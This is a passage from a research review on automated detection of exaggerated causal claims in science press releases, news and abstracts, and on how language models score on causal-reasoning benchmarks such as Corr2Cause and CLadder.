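Several models trained in this way then labelled a large set of new pairs, drawn from 7,741 unlabelled releases and abstracts. A final classifier learned from their combined predictions. The method is called semi-supervised because people labelled only a small part of the training material. Wright and Augenstein extended it by training each model to compare pairs and, at the same time, to describe the strength of single sentences by filling in words such as "estimated" for correlational claims and "proven" for direct causal ones.

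The table gives macro-F1 scores for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

| How the program reaches its answer | Ordinary training | Fill-in-the-blank | Fill-in-the-blank on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the pair directly (100 labelled pairs) | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Grades each sentence (200 labelled sentences) | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Grades each sentence (4,500 labelled sentences) | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

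A program that always answered "same strength" would score about 0.25, so ordinary training on 100 pairs achieved almost nothing. The fill-in-the-blank method helped a lot when labelled data were scarce but only slightly when they were plentiful. The best score, 0.61, is too low to rely on when accusing a particular press release of exaggerating.

Grading did better than direct comparison, but the test favours grading because the official labels came from comparing two grades. Grading can also lead to the right answer when the grades are wrong. For example, a program that grades a correlational abstract as making no claim and a direct causal release as conditional causal has misread both sentences, but it still correctly concludes that the release exaggerates.

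Wright and Augenstein then examined the pairs that every model got wrong. The hardest pairs involved direct causal claims, especially when one sentence was direct and the other conditional, whether the direct one came from the abstract or the release. Pairs in which both sentences made direct causal claims were also hard. The models did best when both sentences were correlational, or when the release exaggerated a correlational abstract. So they were better at noticing a change from "is associated with" to "reduces" than one from "may reduce" to "reduces". This is somewhat reassuring about the 22% figure, because Yu and colleagues counted only changes from correlational to direct causal claims. Training on both tasks helped most with causal claims, particularly in spotting releases that had softened them.

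The test was also easier than practical use, because Wright and Augenstein gave the models the right sentence from each document, while a working tool would have to find it first. They advise caution when using such models in practice, and expect worse results on texts that simplify the science more than press releases do.

### Finer distortions in news and tweets

Wright's doctoral thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2022), argues that labelling scientific claims true or false misses the subtle changes common in science journalism. It proposes finding two passages that discuss the same information, then measuring how the information differs between them. Matching the passages first avoids comparing a headline about one result with a conclusion about another.

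*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to 800 pairs of sentences from medicine, psychology, biology and computer science. Each pair matched a sentence from a paper with one from a news story or a tweet. Crowdworkers with a degree in a relevant field rated causality, certainty, generality (how widely the finding is said to apply) and sensationalism.

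| Change from paper to report | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, or an explicit denial of any relation, becomes causation | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| More certain | 33.0% | 32.9% |
| More general | 42.5% | 67.4% |
| More sensational | 39.6% | 50.6% |

Causal exaggeration was the least common of these changes. A checker that looked only for causal words would miss most of them, such as generalizing a result from older patients with diabetes to everyone with diabetes.

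Rating the features separately also shows that causality and certainty can change in opposite directions. In one pair, the paper confidently reports a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and their adolescent children's dieting. The news version suggests that parents who talk to their kids about weight could cause eating disorders. The news claim is causal and more general, but less certain. Yu and colleagues would not count this as an exaggeration, because on the four-level scale the claim changes from correlational to conditional causal.

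Wührl and colleagues also report that the type of relation changed in 54% of pairs, counting every kind of change. This figure is probably too high. The kappa between annotators was only 0.21 for causality, so two people would often have labelled the same sentence differently. The researchers gave more weight to the more reliable annotators when combining ratings. This reduces the noise but can't remove it, so some apparent changes between paper and report will be differences between annotators.

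Wührl and colleagues then tested whether models could label each finding as causal, correlational or unclear. RoBERTa, trained on most of their data, reached a macro-F1 of 0.57. Three general-purpose models that received only the annotators' instructions and examples did worse, and the best of them, Llama 2, scored 0.46. The researchers did not try to improve the prompts, so these three models might have scored higher with better ones.

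### Tests of current models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested current language models on paired exaggeration detection. The scores for RoBERTa (2019) and Llama 2 (2023) show which pairs were difficult for older models, but they are weak evidence of how often current models would get those pairs wrong.

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to score how far claims in machine-learning papers go beyond the evidence in the same paper. It measures overclaiming in the papers themselves and does not compare them with press releases or news.

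Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, compared pairs of texts for certainty rather than causality. They asked gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, which of two versions of a finding expressed it with more certainty. They presented each pair in both orders so that they could discard answers that depended on which text came first. They also collected ratings of 240 pairs from 129 people, who agreed little with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25).

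The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. A typical person's ratings correlated at 0.34 with the average of the other people's. The model also outperformed an older classifier from Wührl and colleagues by about 0.16. For this task, a current model is at least as good a guide to the average human rating as one human rater.

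Certainty and causality overlap only partly. "Coffee drinking was associated with fewer strokes" and "Coffee reduced strokes" are equally certain, but only the second is causal, so a model could judge certainty perfectly and still miss the exaggeration. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" raises both certainty and claim strength, and the 2021 models did worst on this distinction. The result from Belem and colleagues is a reason to expect current models to do better, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. A new test would need new pairs, because Wright and Augenstein's data have been online since 2021 and current models may have been trained on the answers.

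## Classifier tests on labelled sentences

Software that compares papers with press releases first has to grade individual sentences. Testers check this step by showing a system one sentence and comparing its label with a human's. The system doesn't see the study behind the sentence, so the test measures only how well it reads the wording.

### A classifier for medical conclusions

Yu and colleagues built their four-level scale using sentences from PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts. They sampled observational studies and randomised trials on nutrition, diabetes, obesity, breast cancer and cholesterol, and took the sentences from each abstract's conclusion. Two annotators independently labelled 30 conclusions and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.98), which mainly shows that the cue-word rules are easy to follow. One annotator then labelled the rest and brought doubtful cases to the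 team.

The researchers set aside 65 sentences that made more than one kind of claim, leaving 3,061. They trained four classifiers on four-fifths of these and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until every sentence had been tested once.

| Program | What it works from | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Counts of words and word pairs | 0.77 | 0.72 |
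| BiRNN | The words in order, read in both directions | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| BERT | A language model trained on general text | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| BioBERT | BERT with further training on biomedical papers | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The word-count classifiers label most sentences correctly because the cue words carry much of the information. The language models do considerably better, probably because they can use grammar to tell "reduced the risk" from "had a reduced risk".

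BioBERT's 304 errors fall in a revealing pattern. Each row below shows how it labelled the sentences that people had put in one class.

| Human label | Correlational | Conditional causal | Direct causal | No relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational (998) | 922 | 11 | 11 | 54 |
| Conditional causal (213) | 5 | 182 | 9 | 17 |
| Direct causal (494) | 13 | 14 | 424 | 43 |
| No relationship (1,356) | 65 | 23 | 39 | 1,229 |

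BioBERT confused correlational and direct causal claims in only 24 of 1,492 sentences (1.6%). About four in five of its errors involved the "no relationship" class, so it was worse at telling whether a sentence made a claim at all than at telling the two kinds of claim apart.

Yu and colleagues say that "direct causal" and "no relationship" were the two categories most often confused. "Correlational" and "no relationship" were confused more times (119 against 82), but there are twice as many correlational sentences as direct causal ones. BioBERT labelled 8.7% of direct causal sentences as "no relationship", compared with 5.4% of correlational ones.

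Many of the false alarms came from cue words in sentences that report no finding. Examples include a statement that nurses' training "is critical to achieving positive results" and a question about why children's nutrition had not improved. BioBERT also missed causal claims built around nouns, such as "the key role of" exercise. A statement that a high body mass index and a history of smoking "are cause for caution" was also counted as a miss, but BioBERT was arguably right, since "cause" here means "reason".

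Conditional causal claims had the lowest F1 score, 0.82, and were the rarest class. More labels of the same kind would probably not improve overall accuracy much, because it levelled off at about 1,500 training sentences.

### Social science sentences

Social scientists often write about causes indirectly, so a classifier trained on other text may miss their claims. In *Capturing causal claims*, Norouzi, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) tested this on sentences from the full text of papers about human cooperation. One of them labelled the sentences and marked 117 as possibly ambiguous, and the whole team then reviewed those 117 (kappa 0.76). The final set had 529 causal and 529 non-causal sentences.

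They fine-tuned five language models, meaning they trained them further on labelled examples. They trained one version of each model on several thousand general sentences, mostly from news and the web, another on about 740 of the social science sentences, and a third on both sets. The table gives macro-F1 on social science sentences not used in training.

| Model | General training | Social science training | Both |
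|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| SciBERT (trained on scientific papers) | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Training on a few hundred sentences from the field being tested helped more than training on thousands from elsewhere. The gain did not carry over to the general test set, where BERT trained only on social science sentences found just 31% of the causal sentences.

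Norouzi and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between fields, but the two sets also define causation differently. The general set counts a person's motives as causes, as in a sentence labelled causal about a woman who wants to go back to a clinic "because she knows everyone there". A model trained on such sentences has learned a broader idea of causation, as well as a different vocabulary.

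The best version of BERT found 94% of the causal sentences but also flagged 17% of the others, often descriptions of experimental set-ups or of what hypothetical players would do in a game. Half of the test sentences were causal, so its precision (the share of flagged sentences that were causal) was 0.85. Norouzi and colleagues want to scan whole papers, where causal sentences are presumably much rarer. If one sentence in ten were causal, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.38.

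### Prompted GPT models

A general-purpose model can attempt the same task from written instructions, without fine-tuning. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT Family of Models for Biomedical Reasoning and Classification*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) tried this with the PubMed sentences. Their simplest prompt gave the sentence and asked for its category. The most elaborate prompt first showed four labelled sentences, one for each category, with the reasoning for each label, and told the model to think step by step.

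They set aside a fifth of the sentences, about 610, for choosing prompts and training the conventional programs. All scores come from the other four-fifths.

| System | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5, question only | 0.29 |
| GPT-4, question only | 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5, four examples | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5, four examples with reasoning | 0.65 |
| GPT-4, four examples with reasoning | 0.68 |
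| Word counts, about 610 training sentences | 0.68 |
| BioBERT, about 120 training sentences | 0.60 |
| BioBERT, about 310 training sentences | 0.76 |
| BioBERT, about 610 training sentences | 0.85 |

GPT-4 did little better than chance when given only the question. Adding four examples more than doubled its score, so much of its trouble was probably with the labelling scheme. GPT-4 very likely could tell "is associated with" from "reduces", but a reader could not infer from ordinary English that "may reduce" has its own category, or that a recommendation containing the word "improve" is labelled "no relationship".

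BioBERT's advantage also depends on how many labelled sentences it is trained on. GPT-4 with four examples did better than BioBERT trained on 120 sentences, but worse than BioBERT trained on 310. In 2023, training the small model was therefore the better choice for someone with a few hundred labelled sentences. Chen and colleagues spent 78 hours getting the best results from prompts, mostly working on the prompts and running the models, while BioBERT took about five minutes.

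Wang and Yu cite this comparison and one other, both from 2023, to support their statement that their classifier does better than ChatGPT-type models. The comparisons supported the choice of BioBERT at the time, but they don't show that it would beat a leading model of 2026. A rerun would also need fresh sentences, because the PubMed set has been public since 2019.

### A benchmark with explicit and implicit wording

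In *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts*, Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on passages from 12 datasets. In the detection tasks, models classified passages by whether they contained a causal relationship. The basic prompt told the model it was a causal reasoning expert and defined a causal relationship as one where the text states as fact that a cause produces an effect. It listed correlations, hypotheticals and reported claims ("studies show") as non-causal. Other versions added three examples, an instruction to think step by step, or both.

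Average detection scores were low, ranging from 1.2% for Llama-3.2-3B to 49.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Scores near zero come mostly from missing answers, which the benchmark counts as wrong. Poor understanding alone can't explain them, because random guessing would get about half of a set of yes-or-no questions right. On the first task, Llama-3.2-3B gave a usable answer to at most 7 of 729 questions, whichever prompt it received. The DeepSeek model answered 692 with the step-by-step prompt and got 69% of those right.

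The benchmark separates explicit passages, which contain a causal marker such as "caused by", from implicit ones, which don't. Its example of an implicit causal sentence is "Smoking damages the lungs." Under Yu and colleagues' definitions, this would be a direct causal claim, so it is less implicit than the label suggests. In the explicit task, the non-causal passages also contain markers, as in "The cause of the rash is unknown."

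The next table covers single-sentence passages and three models that answered nearly every question. The false-alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall.

| Model and prompt | Explicit: causal found | Explicit: false alarms | Implicit: causal found | Implicit: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, step by step | 90% | 56% | 85% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, three examples | 71% | 52% | 58% | 9% |
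| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, three examples | 46% | 29% | 53% | 5% |

The models in the table seem to treat a causal marker as a sign of a causal claim, even when the sentence makes none. Without the markers, they lost few or no correct detections, except for Mistral, and their false alarms fell by half or more. BioBERT made the same kind of mistake with the PubMed sentences, though far less often. Anuyah and colleagues conclude instead that models do worse when causal markers are absent. DeepSeek's F1 score did fall, from 0.75 to 0.69, but F1 tends to fall when true cases are rarer, and only 31% of the implicit passages are causal, compared with 52% of the explicit ones.

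On passages of more than one sentence, a model can score well without reliably telling causal passages from non-causal ones. In the explicit version of this task, 90 of 125 passages were causal. With the basic prompt, the DeepSeek model was right on 73% and had an F1 score of 0.83, but it called 28 of the 35 non-causal passages causal. Always answering "causal" would have scored 72% and 0.84.

Human annotators did much better than the models, finding 95% of the causal relationships. The benchmark kept only passages on which all the annotators agreed, so ambiguous labels are unlikely to explain the gap. However, the annotators had detailed guidelines, while the models had a few lines of instruction. The models were also fairly small open ones, and none was close to the most capable available by late 2026.

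Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* that models often misidentify causal relations unless the text states them very clearly. They attribute these errors to word order, redundant detail and the distance between cause and effect in the text. They also argue on theoretical grounds that a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal model predicts each variable only from its direct causes, so learning the first kind of prediction does not guarantee the ability to make the second.

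That is a reasonable objection to letting a model decide what causes what, but a weaker one to using a model to read the wording. Whether a sentence says that coffee "reduces" strokes depends on its English, and a program can learn to recognize such claims from patterns in text, as BioBERT did when it swapped causal and correlational labels in only 24 of 1,492 sentences.

### The same sentence under different definitions

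The scores so far come from tests that define "causal" differently. The table applies each definition to sentences about the invented coffee study.

| Sentence | Yu and colleagues | Wang and Yu | Norouzi and colleagues | Anuyah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Coffee reduces the risk of stroke." | Direct causal | Causal | Causal | Causal |
| "Coffee may reduce the risk of stroke." | Conditional causal | Correlational | Causal | Non-causal |
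| "Studies show that coffee reduces the risk of stroke." | No stated rule | No stated rule | Causal | Non-causal |
| "Coffee drinking was associated with fewer strokes." | Correlational | Correlational | Non-causal | Non-causal |
| "Future studies should record how people brew coffee." | No relationship | Neither | Non-causal | Non-causal |

The rows for "may reduce" and "studies show" make the results hardest to compare. Norouzi and colleagues' examples of causal sentences include one reporting that an earlier study "suggests that behaving dishonestly leads to the forgetting of rules". A model that followed their labels perfectly would get such sentences wrong on the 2026 benchmark. Some of the false alarms on that benchmark may therefore be correct under a slightly different definition of a causal claim. The 0.89 for BERT and the 49.6% for the DeepSeek model can't be compared, even roughly.

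The rule about reported claims is awkward for literature reviews, because much of a review consists of sentences about what studies show. A system that treats all of these sentences as non-causal would miss the ones that need checking.

The tests with two classes group correlational claims with sentences that make no claim, so a system could score well by recognising sentences about methods and recommendations while still mistaking many correlations for causes. Among the tests covered here, only those using the PubMed labels measure how often a system confuses a correlational claim with a causal one.

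### Reading a model's probabilities

A tester can avoid missing answers by reading the model's probabilities instead of asking it to write an answer. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, uses a prompt that sets out the task and stops just before the answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the tester can look up the probabilities of "True" and "False" as answers to whether a statement is causal. Katz compares the *surprisal* of each option, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, and takes the option with the lower surprisal as the model's answer.

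The same method works for ratings. Suppose the prompt asks how causal a sentence is from 1 to 5, and the model gives the five numbers probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.20. Its rating is 4. The entropy of the probabilities, which measures their spread, is about 1.7 bits on a scale from 0 (certainty) to 2.3 (an even split).

Katz tried this on four kinds of task, including identifying causal statements. The surprisal curves had clear low points near the expected ratings, and entropy tended to separate ambiguous items from easy ones. These results describe the shape of the curves and aren't accuracy scores like those above. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and a careless prompt can split the probability of one answer between spellings such as "True" and "true".

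Trained readers disagree about how causal "associate" sounds, so a spread of ratings suits this subject better than a single label, which discards the variation in both the readers' ratings and the model's probabilities. A test could check whether the model's probabilities divide in the same way as the readers do.

### Counting causal conclusions in bulk

Researchers also use these classifiers to measure how common causal language is. Yu and colleagues ran theirs on the conclusions of 37,746 observational studies. Among the English-language papers that made some claim, 32.4% included at least one direct causal sentence.

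Wang and Yu (2026), in *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?*, extended this to 91,933 abstracts and found causal claims in 31.7%. They counted a conclusion as causal if it had at least one causal sentence. In an earlier version, they found causal claims in 31.0% of 81,132 abstracts. Their classifier is again BioBERT trained on the PubMed sentences, but with three classes, because they merge conditional causal claims with correlational ones. Its macro-F1 is 0.89.

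The percentage depends on which papers are counted in the total. Wang and Yu started from 118,711 papers with suitable conclusions and dropped those that made neither a causal nor a correlational claim. About 25% of all 118,711 had a causal conclusion.

Classifier errors also affect the figure, and the size of the effect is easy to work out. *Sensitivity* is another name for recall, here the share of causal conclusions that the classifier flags. *Specificity* is the share of other conclusions that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

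observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 and the classifier flags 31% of conclusions as causal. The true rate of causal conclusions is then (0.31 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.21 ÷ 0.80, or about 26%. In 1,000 conclusions, the classifier would flag about 236 of the 262 causal ones and 74 of the 738 others, or 310 in total. Nearly a quarter of its flags would be wrong, and the 31% figure would be about five points too high.

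Those error rates are assumptions. The confusion matrix from Yu and colleagues gives a sensitivity of 0.86 for direct causal sentences (424 of 494) and a specificity of 0.98 (2,508 of 2,567). With these values the correction goes the other way, raising an observed 31% to about 34%. A classifier that misses many causal claims but wrongly flags few other sentences will underestimate the total unless causal claims are rare.

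Even this correction is rough, because the error rates apply to sentences and the 31% applies to whole conclusions. The classifier has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer conclusion. If every conclusion had two sentences, at most one of them causal, and errors were independent, specificity would fall to about 0.95 and the corrected rate would be about 32%. The original figure therefore looks about right, provided the classifier does as well on new papers as it did on the test sentences. Labelling a random sample of the new conclusions by hand would show whether it does.

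Comparisons between groups of authors need more care than the overall rate, because a classifier that makes more mistakes on one group's writing can create or hide a difference between groups. Wang and Yu report that causal claims are more common among less experienced authors, smaller teams, papers with a male last author, and authors from countries whose cultures are less tolerant of uncertainty. Authors writing in a second language may phrase things in ways that the training sentences don't cover, and Wang and Yu acknowledge that they can't fully separate culture from language.

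Classifier errors alone are unlikely to explain the large gaps between countries. In the 2019 data, the classifier found direct causal language in 42.1% of papers from Germany and 27.7% from the United States. Suppose the true rate was 30% in both countries and the classifier caught 86% of causal conclusions in each. To produce the observed figures, it would have to mislabel 23% of the non-causal German conclusions as causal, but only 3% of the American ones.

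The result for last authors is much more fragile. Papers with a male last author had about 6% higher odds of a causal claim, a difference of little more than one percentage point when the overall rate is around 30%. A false-alarm rate two percentage points higher for those papers would be enough to produce that difference.

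## Formal benchmarks that ask models to infer causation from stated correlations

Formal benchmarks test whether a model can reason about what might explain a correlation, which a classifier doesn't need to do to label a sentence as correlational. Each problem lists which variables correlate and which don't, often using letters instead of names, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows. This tests the logic of inferring causes from correlations, which is one part of judging whether evidence supports a causal claim, but leaves out most of what a reader would know about the subject or study design.

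### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. For the invented coffee study, the graph is coffee ← exercise → stroke, because exercise affects both coffee drinking and stroke, and coffee does not affect stroke.

The graph determines which variables correlate. Three patterns do most of the work:

- **Chain** (A → B → C): A and C correlate, but they are independent once we hold B fixed.
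- **Fork** (A ← B → C): the same is true.
- **Collider** (A → B ← C): A and C are independent, but they correlate once we hold B fixed.

Holding B fixed means comparing only cases with the same value of B, such as people within one row of the coffee table. The collider is the least intuitive pattern. Suppose only rain and a sprinkler can wet a lawn, and the sprinkler runs on a timer regardless of the weather. Knowing that it rained doesn't help predict whether the sprinkler ran. But if the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler must have run. Looking only at days when the lawn is wet therefore creates a correlation between two unrelated causes.

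The chain and the fork imply the same correlations and independencies, so they cannot be distinguished by correlations alone. Graphs that share all their independencies form a *Markov equivalence class*. They have the same connections, ignoring direction, and share every collider whose two causes are not directly connected.

Inferring a causal graph from correlations also requires assuming *faithfulness*, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph implies it. This assumption fails if two effects cancel exactly. For example, if coffee raised the risk of stroke through blood pressure and lowered it by the same amount through exercise, coffee and stroke would look unrelated.

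### Two cases with three variables

Both of these cases assume faithfulness and no hidden common causes.

In the first case, A correlates with B, B correlates with C, and A and C are independent. A and C can't be directly connected, or they would correlate, so the only connections are between A and B and between B and C. A chain or a fork would also make A and C correlate, so the graph must be the collider A → B ← C. The correlations alone are therefore enough to establish that A and C each cause B.

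In the second case, all three pairs correlate, but A and C are independent once we hold B fixed. This excludes the collider and leaves three graphs:

- A → B → C
- A ← B ← C
- A ← B → C

"A causes B" is true only in the first, so it doesn't follow from the correlations. They don't show that it is false, either.

The coffee study is an example of the second case, with coffee as A, exercise as B and stroke as C. Coffee and stroke correlate overall but not within either row of the table. The same numbers would appear if coffee gave people the energy to exercise and so prevented strokes (coffee → exercise → stroke). They would also appear if strokes reduced exercise and less exercise reduced coffee drinking. Ruling out these explanations requires information from outside the table, such as that people exercised first and drank coffee afterwards, and that the strokes came last.

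### How Corr2Cause turns graphs into questions

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built a benchmark called Corr2Cause from this logic.

1. They generated all 6,325 distinct graphs with two to six variables.
2. A program worked out the independencies in each graph and sorted the graphs into 2,376 equivalence classes.
3. For each pair of variables, they wrote six hypotheses: that the first causes the second directly, that it does so indirectly, the same two claims in reverse, that the pair has a common cause, and that it has a common effect.
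4. They labelled a hypothesis valid if it held in every graph of the class, and invalid otherwise.
5. They put the correlations and independencies into English, introduced as a "closed system" of variables, which rules out hidden causes.

This produced more than 200,000 items. With two variables, no hypothesis is valid, because A → B and B → A imply the same correlation. With three variables, 3 of the 90 items are valid. Their hypotheses, all from the first case above, are that A causes B, that C causes B, and that A and C have a common effect.

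Larger graphs have more valid hypotheses because a collider can settle the direction of other arrows. Suppose we add a variable D to the first case that correlates with the other three but is independent of A and C once we hold B fixed. If D caused B, A and D would be separate causes of B and would be independent of each other. They correlate, so B must cause D.

### Why accuracy misleads

About 15% of the hypotheses in the test set are valid, so a program that always answers "invalid" is right about 85% of the time. Researchers therefore report the F1 score for valid hypotheses, given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

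The table converts published precision and recall into approximate counts for 1,000 items, 152 of them valid. The first four rows use results from Jin and colleagues' paper. The o3-mini rows use results from *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025), which repeated the test with newer models.

| System | Valid claims found (of 152) | Invalid claims accepted (of 848) | Accuracy | F1 |
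|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "invalid" | 0 | 0 | 85% | 0 |
| Always "valid" | 152 | 848 | 15% | 26.4 |
| Random guessing | 48 | 267 | 63% | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 | 72 | 274 | 65% | 29.1 |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 95 | 41 | 90% | 66.3 |
| o3-mini, four-stage pipeline | 118 | 12 | 95% | 83.8 |

GPT-4 is less accurate than the program that always answers "invalid", and o3-mini with one prompt is only slightly more accurate than that program. Their F1 scores differ clearly across all three.

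F1 has its own weakness, which is that it rewards saying "valid" more often. If a share *p* of the items is valid and a guesser says "valid" at random to a share *q* of them, then

F1 = 2*pq* ÷ (*p* + *q*).

With *p* at 0.152, a guesser scores 20 by accepting about a third of the items and 26 by accepting them all. The higher figure is the fairer baseline, and GPT-4 beat it by less than three points.

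### The 2023 results

Jin and colleagues tested 17 models that had no training on the benchmark. The best was BART MNLI, a small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with an F1 of 33.4. LLaMA-7B, Alpaca-7B and GPT-3 Babbage scored about 27, but only because they accepted nearly every claim. They accepted at least 97% of the valid claims, but about 84% of the claims they accepted were invalid.

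Models trained on the benchmark's own examples scored well on its original test but much worse when the wording or variable names changed. RoBERTa-Large MNLI reached an F1 of 94.7, which fell to 55.5 when Jin and colleagues reworded the hypotheses without changing their meaning. In a separate test, they kept the wording but reversed the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y, and the model's score fell to 67.9. GPT2-Large fell further in that test, from 94.3 to 32.0. Neither change affects whether a causal claim follows, so these models had mostly learned patterns in the text.

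### Corr2Cause with reasoning models

The models in Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar's study, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The single prompt told them to use the PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring causal graphs, and summarised its steps:

1. Start with every pair of variables connected, and remove the connection between any two that are independent, whether outright or once other variables are held fixed.
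2. Find the colliders.
3. Work out which other arrows now have only one possible direction, like the arrow from B to D above.
4. Check whether the hypothesis holds in every graph that remains.

The pipeline gave each step its own prompt, and ordinary software extracted the model's answer and passed it to the next prompt. This raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 64.6 to 79.8 and o3-mini's from 66.3 to 83.8, but o3-mini used almost three times as much text per item.

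o3-mini's F1 fell at each step of the pipeline, from 1.00 for the connections to 0.99 for the colliders, 0.95 for the remaining arrows and 0.84 for the final judgement. Some of the last drop comes from earlier mistakes, but most of it occurs when the model has to decide whether a claim must be true or only could be.

Even the one-prompt score depends on considerable help, because the prompt supplies the method. Sun, Nogueira and Silva tested the effect of such help on another reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, in *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025). The model's F1 was 32.7 when asked only for a yes or no, and 48.3 when it first had to write down the correlations as a graph.

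A 2026 result seems less encouraging for models working alone. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) reports that GLM-5.1 had an F1 of 34.2 when asked directly, and 93.2 when it answered small questions about interventions and an outside program combined the answers. The paper also offers a proof that the usual training methods cannot separate graphs with nearly identical correlations.

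There are reasons to be cautious about this paper. Corr2Cause gives the same label to the chain and the fork in the paper's main example because the two are equivalent, but the paper treats them as needing opposite labels. The paper's test set is more than six times the size of the published Corr2Cause test set, and the paper reports two different accuracies for the same GLM-5.1 set-up. Its extended benchmark, with up to 24 variables, contains only invalid hypotheses, so a program that always answered "invalid" would get a perfect score.

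The o3-mini results are more informative, but o3-mini was a small, inexpensive model from early 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably score higher on the same items.

### CLadder's three levels of question

Corr2Cause gives a model correlations and tests it on the causal graph. CLadder, another 2023 benchmark led by Jin, usually gives the model the graph and some probabilities, then tests it with a yes-or-no question about a short story. The coffee study can illustrate the three levels of CLadder's questions.

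*Association* questions are about what we would observe, such as whether coffee drinkers are less likely to have a stroke. The answer is yes, because 2.8% of coffee drinkers have a stroke, compared with 5.2% of non-drinkers.

*Intervention* questions ask what would happen if we changed something. Would there be fewer strokes if everyone drank coffee? We need the stroke rate among drinkers at each level of exercise, weighted by how common that level is in the whole population:

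P(stroke | do(coffee)) = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.04.

The "do" marks an action rather than an observation. The same sum for no coffee also gives 4%, so the answer is no.

*Counterfactual* questions are about how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different. Suppose Ann drank no coffee and had a stroke. Would coffee have prevented it? The two 4% rates aren't enough to answer this, because coffee might prevent strokes in some people and cause just as many in others. But the graph has no arrows leading from coffee to stroke, directly or through exercise, so Ann would have had the stroke anyway.

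*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) explains that a CLadder question requires a model to interpret the story, recognise the type of question, express it formally and do the calculation.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) report the most recent scores in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, based on 9,866 new questions they generated with CLadder's software. The table shows their average score at each level. Guessing would score about 50%.

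| System | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63% | 81% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 74% | 92% | 77% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 96% | 95% | 92% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, with reasoning | 92% | 95% | 93% | 94% |
| Random forest | 93% | 95% | 72% | 87% |

Current reasoning models answer almost all the questions correctly, with little difference between the levels. Newer models may do better still. GPT-6 has higher pass rates than GPT-5.5 on both leaderboards of *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for causal reasoning in AI agents that do data science (96% against 81%, and 90% against 69%).

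### What CLadder scores measure

The last row of the table is a reason to doubt that these scores are evidence of causal reasoning. It reports the result for a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. Clarke and colleagues gave it only superficial features of each question, such as its length, whether it contained certain phrases, and which of the first two probabilities was larger. After training on other CLadder questions, it scored 87%.

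CLadder is *procedurally generated*, meaning that software fills in templates with stories, graphs and numbers, then computes the right answers. Testers like this approach because they can produce questions that no model has seen. But the software also leaves regularities in every set of questions it produces, and Clarke and colleagues found several.

Many of CLadder's questions about average effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". The comparison is nearly always right in CLadder, although confounding should make such shortcuts unsafe, as it does in the coffee study. For questions about collider bias, the answer depends only on whether the question is worded positively (one thing affects another) or negatively (it does *not*). The random forest got all of these right, while GPT-5.6-sol with reasoning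 got 70%.

Clarke and colleagues then deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background and the description of the graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities needed for the calculation, accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above the expected 50%. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

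They conclude that the models have most likely learned the generator's patterns from CLadder questions in their training data. The questions have been public since 2023, and small models learn the patterns easily. Four open models scored between 52% and 64% before training on 2,000 examples, and all scored above 80% afterward.

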